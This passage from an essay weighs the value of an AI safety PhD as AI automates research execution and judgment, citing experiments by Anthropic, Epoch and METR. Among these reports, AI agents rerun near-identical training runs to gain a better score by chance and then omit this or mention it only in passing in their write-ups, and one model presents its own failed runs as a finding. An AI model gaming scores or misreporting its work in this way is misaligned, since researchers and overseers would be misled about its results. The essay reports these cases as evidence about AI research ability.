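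A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of automation change the advantage of being a research lead. Suppose a lead and an engineer work on similar projects. The lead spends nine weeks executing each project and one week choosing the idea and interpreting the result. The engineer executes 1.5 times as fast, but 30% of the lead's projects produce something useful, compared with 15% of the engineer's. The table shows how many useful results each would produce in a 50-week year.

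| Situation | Engineer | Research lead | Lead's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 times |
| AI makes execution ten times as fast | 4.7 | 7.9 | 1.7 times |
| AI advice also raises the engineer's success rate to 25% | 7.8 | 7.9 | None |

The lead pulls ahead in the second row because the engineer's strength, quick execution, no longer saves much time. If computing power limited both to the same number of projects, the lead's advantage would be a full factor of two.

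In the third row, the lead no longer has an advantage, although the AI's judgment is still worse than the lead's. The AI only has to help people with little judgment of their own enough to close the gap. This row assumes that the lead gains nothing from the AI's advice. If that advice raised the lead's success rate to 35%, the lead would still be about 1.2 times as productive.

These numbers are invented, but they show what to look for in the evidence, which is how much better AI is at execution than at choosing and interpreting experiments. A PhD is worth more the larger that gap is.

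### What AI does well and badly in research

AI is already better than people at some tightly specified experiments. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI system. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

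Anthropic has also had agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in alignment. It matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0% means the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents that proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

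The agents had perhaps eight to ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, but each hour cost only around $22 in computing, so the extra time is a weak reason to discount their result. It matters more that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. A research lead is supposed to ask whether a method will work outside the experiment.

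Agents did much worse in a test by Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether an agent could invent a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers, which teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the published improvement, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Sol seemed to have copied it from earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help.

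Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still didn't match it, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text. So AI has difficulty carrying out ideas, not just choosing them, at least in projects this long.

This is a hard test, though, because the researchers picked a paper that had succeeded, and most human teams with the same computing budget probably wouldn't have matched it. The test also covers only one paper. The supervision problem may have had more easy ideas left to find, which would explain some of the difference between 97% and 15%.

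Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A first-year PhD student might make the same mistake, but a decent advisor would catch it within a week.

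In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. On research tasks, the models did poorly at much of what a research lead does: they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

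But if the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in about three weeks. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and a test that drops the tasks AI has mastered will understate progress.

Some measures of judgment are rising too. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while investigating a problem, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The increase over five months is more informative than the percentages themselves, which don't mean that the models have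 better judgment than the researchers, since the researcher had gone wrong in every case.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At that rate, the share would pass 75% in August 2027, before the student's first PhD seminar, but there are good reasons not to extrapolate this way. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, the easiest work presumably went first, and leading a project is different from deciding that it is worth doing.

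In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and in a March poll the median member of its research teams reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. But METR estimated that the company's AI progress had only about doubled in speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

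Lines of code exaggerate productivity, as Anthropic admits, so part of that difference isn't real. The rest suggests that something other than execution now limits progress. It could be judgment, which would favor the PhD, or computing power, and no public evidence shows which. Even so, the end of 2026 looks most like the second row of the table, with some movement toward the third.

### Where would research taste come from?

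Senior researchers have usually taken on junior engineers and students partly because they needed help with experiments, and the juniors have developed research taste by doing that work. If an agent does the experiments better, senior researchers have less reason to take on anyone, which would make the shortage of supervisors worse. A PhD is partly protected from this because universities exist to train people, but many students live on grants that pay for research, and a professor could decide to spend the money on agents.

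Agents could also make practice faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older model achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup from changing the model alone.

Agents could shorten a student's training a lot, but it would still take years. Gleave allows six months for testing an idea, so testing ten takes five years. If half of that time is hands-on work and agents make it go 1.8 times as fast, the student can test ten ideas in just under four years. Even with a tenfold speedup she would still need almost three, because she also has to wait for training runs and comments and write up the results.

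All this assumes that she learns as much from each experiment as she would have by doing it herself, which seems doubtful. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, against 67% for the others. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code. The experiment covered a single short task, so it can't show what happens over years, and it tested knowledge of a library, not research taste. But the result fits what employers say about juniors who accept whatever the agent produces.

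Working researchers have similar worries. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, some feared losing the deep technical skill they need to check Claude's work, and some said they collaborated less with colleagues. An employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* said that Claude is faster at small favors, like helping someone get a script running, but that each request to Claude is a lost chance to work with another person. A senior researcher often first notices that a junior is about to waste a month when the junior asks for this kind of help.

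Research taste also depends on honest feedback. In Owen and Bye's experiment, both models reran nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention it. An experienced researcher might be suspicious of such a report, but a beginner who believed it would conclude that a bad idea had worked. If this happened often, running more experiments would make her judgment worse.

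She can guard against some of this by writing down what she expects and why before each run, looking at the raw data before reading the agent's summary, and repeating a few experiments by hand. Agents could run several experiments a day, so she would find out hundreds of times a year whether she had predicted correctly. But these would mostly be small questions, and learning whether a two-year research agenda was a good idea still takes about two years.

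An AI mentor might help with the larger questions. Gleave's case for the PhD rests partly on weekly verdicts from an experienced advisor, and a model could give them hourly. A model only has to judge ideas better than the student does to be a useful teacher, so there may be a period when AI can teach research taste but can't yet replace research leads. That period may already have begun for next steps within a project, but probably not for whole projects, given how badly the models in Hong's tests picked out key findings. A student who learned to predict such a model's verdicts would also learn its mistakes.

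If AI mentoring becomes good, it will help people on every route. It would probably help most where human mentors are scarce, so it could narrow the difference between a PhD and a fellowship followed by a job.

### What this means for a PhD begun in 2027

If employers are right, demand for junior execution work will have been falling for at least two and a half years by the time the student finishes an American PhD in 2033. She would then gain little from a PhD spent mostly writing and debugging her own code.

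Suppose that she makes good use of it and becomes a research lead, and that a year of PhD research is worth half a year of the work she would otherwise do. The table uses the advantages from the earlier calculation, and her deadline is the date when AI takes over judgment. The last column assumes a constant yearly chance that AI takes over judgment, instead of a known date.

| Lead's advantage | Earliest deadline at which the PhD pays off, if she knows it | Earliest median deadline, if she doesn't |
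|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (no AI) | 2040 | 2034 |
| 1.7 times (fast execution) | 2037 | 2032 |
| 2 times (computing power is the limit) | 2036 | 2031 |

Automating execution therefore lets her enroll with a median timeline about two to four years shorter than before, as long as the PhD teaches her judgment.

The automation of judgment can easily cancel this. If her median date for it is the start of 2030, the PhD would have to make her later work about 3.3 times as valuable to be worthwhile, well above anything in the table. With the same median, a three-year European PhD would be worthwhile if it gave her the same 1.7-fold advantage, though she would have less time to gain that advantage.

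AI may take over some kinds of research judgment before others. Developers can train and test an AI's ability to predict whether an experiment will work, because they can run thousands of experiments and check the answers. It is much harder to check whether a result matters for safety, or whether a method will hold up on a system more capable than any yet tested, so people may be useful for longer in those decisions. Unfortunately, Gleave and his critics mostly agree that an ordinary PhD teaches students to predict whether experiments will work but does very little to prepare them for these other decisions.

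If AI automates judgment, a PhD in a department where nobody works on safety would therefore lose value first. A PhD with an advisor who argues with the student every week about which results matter, and who lets agents do most of the coding, should keep its value longer and gain more in the meantime from experiments that are easier to run.
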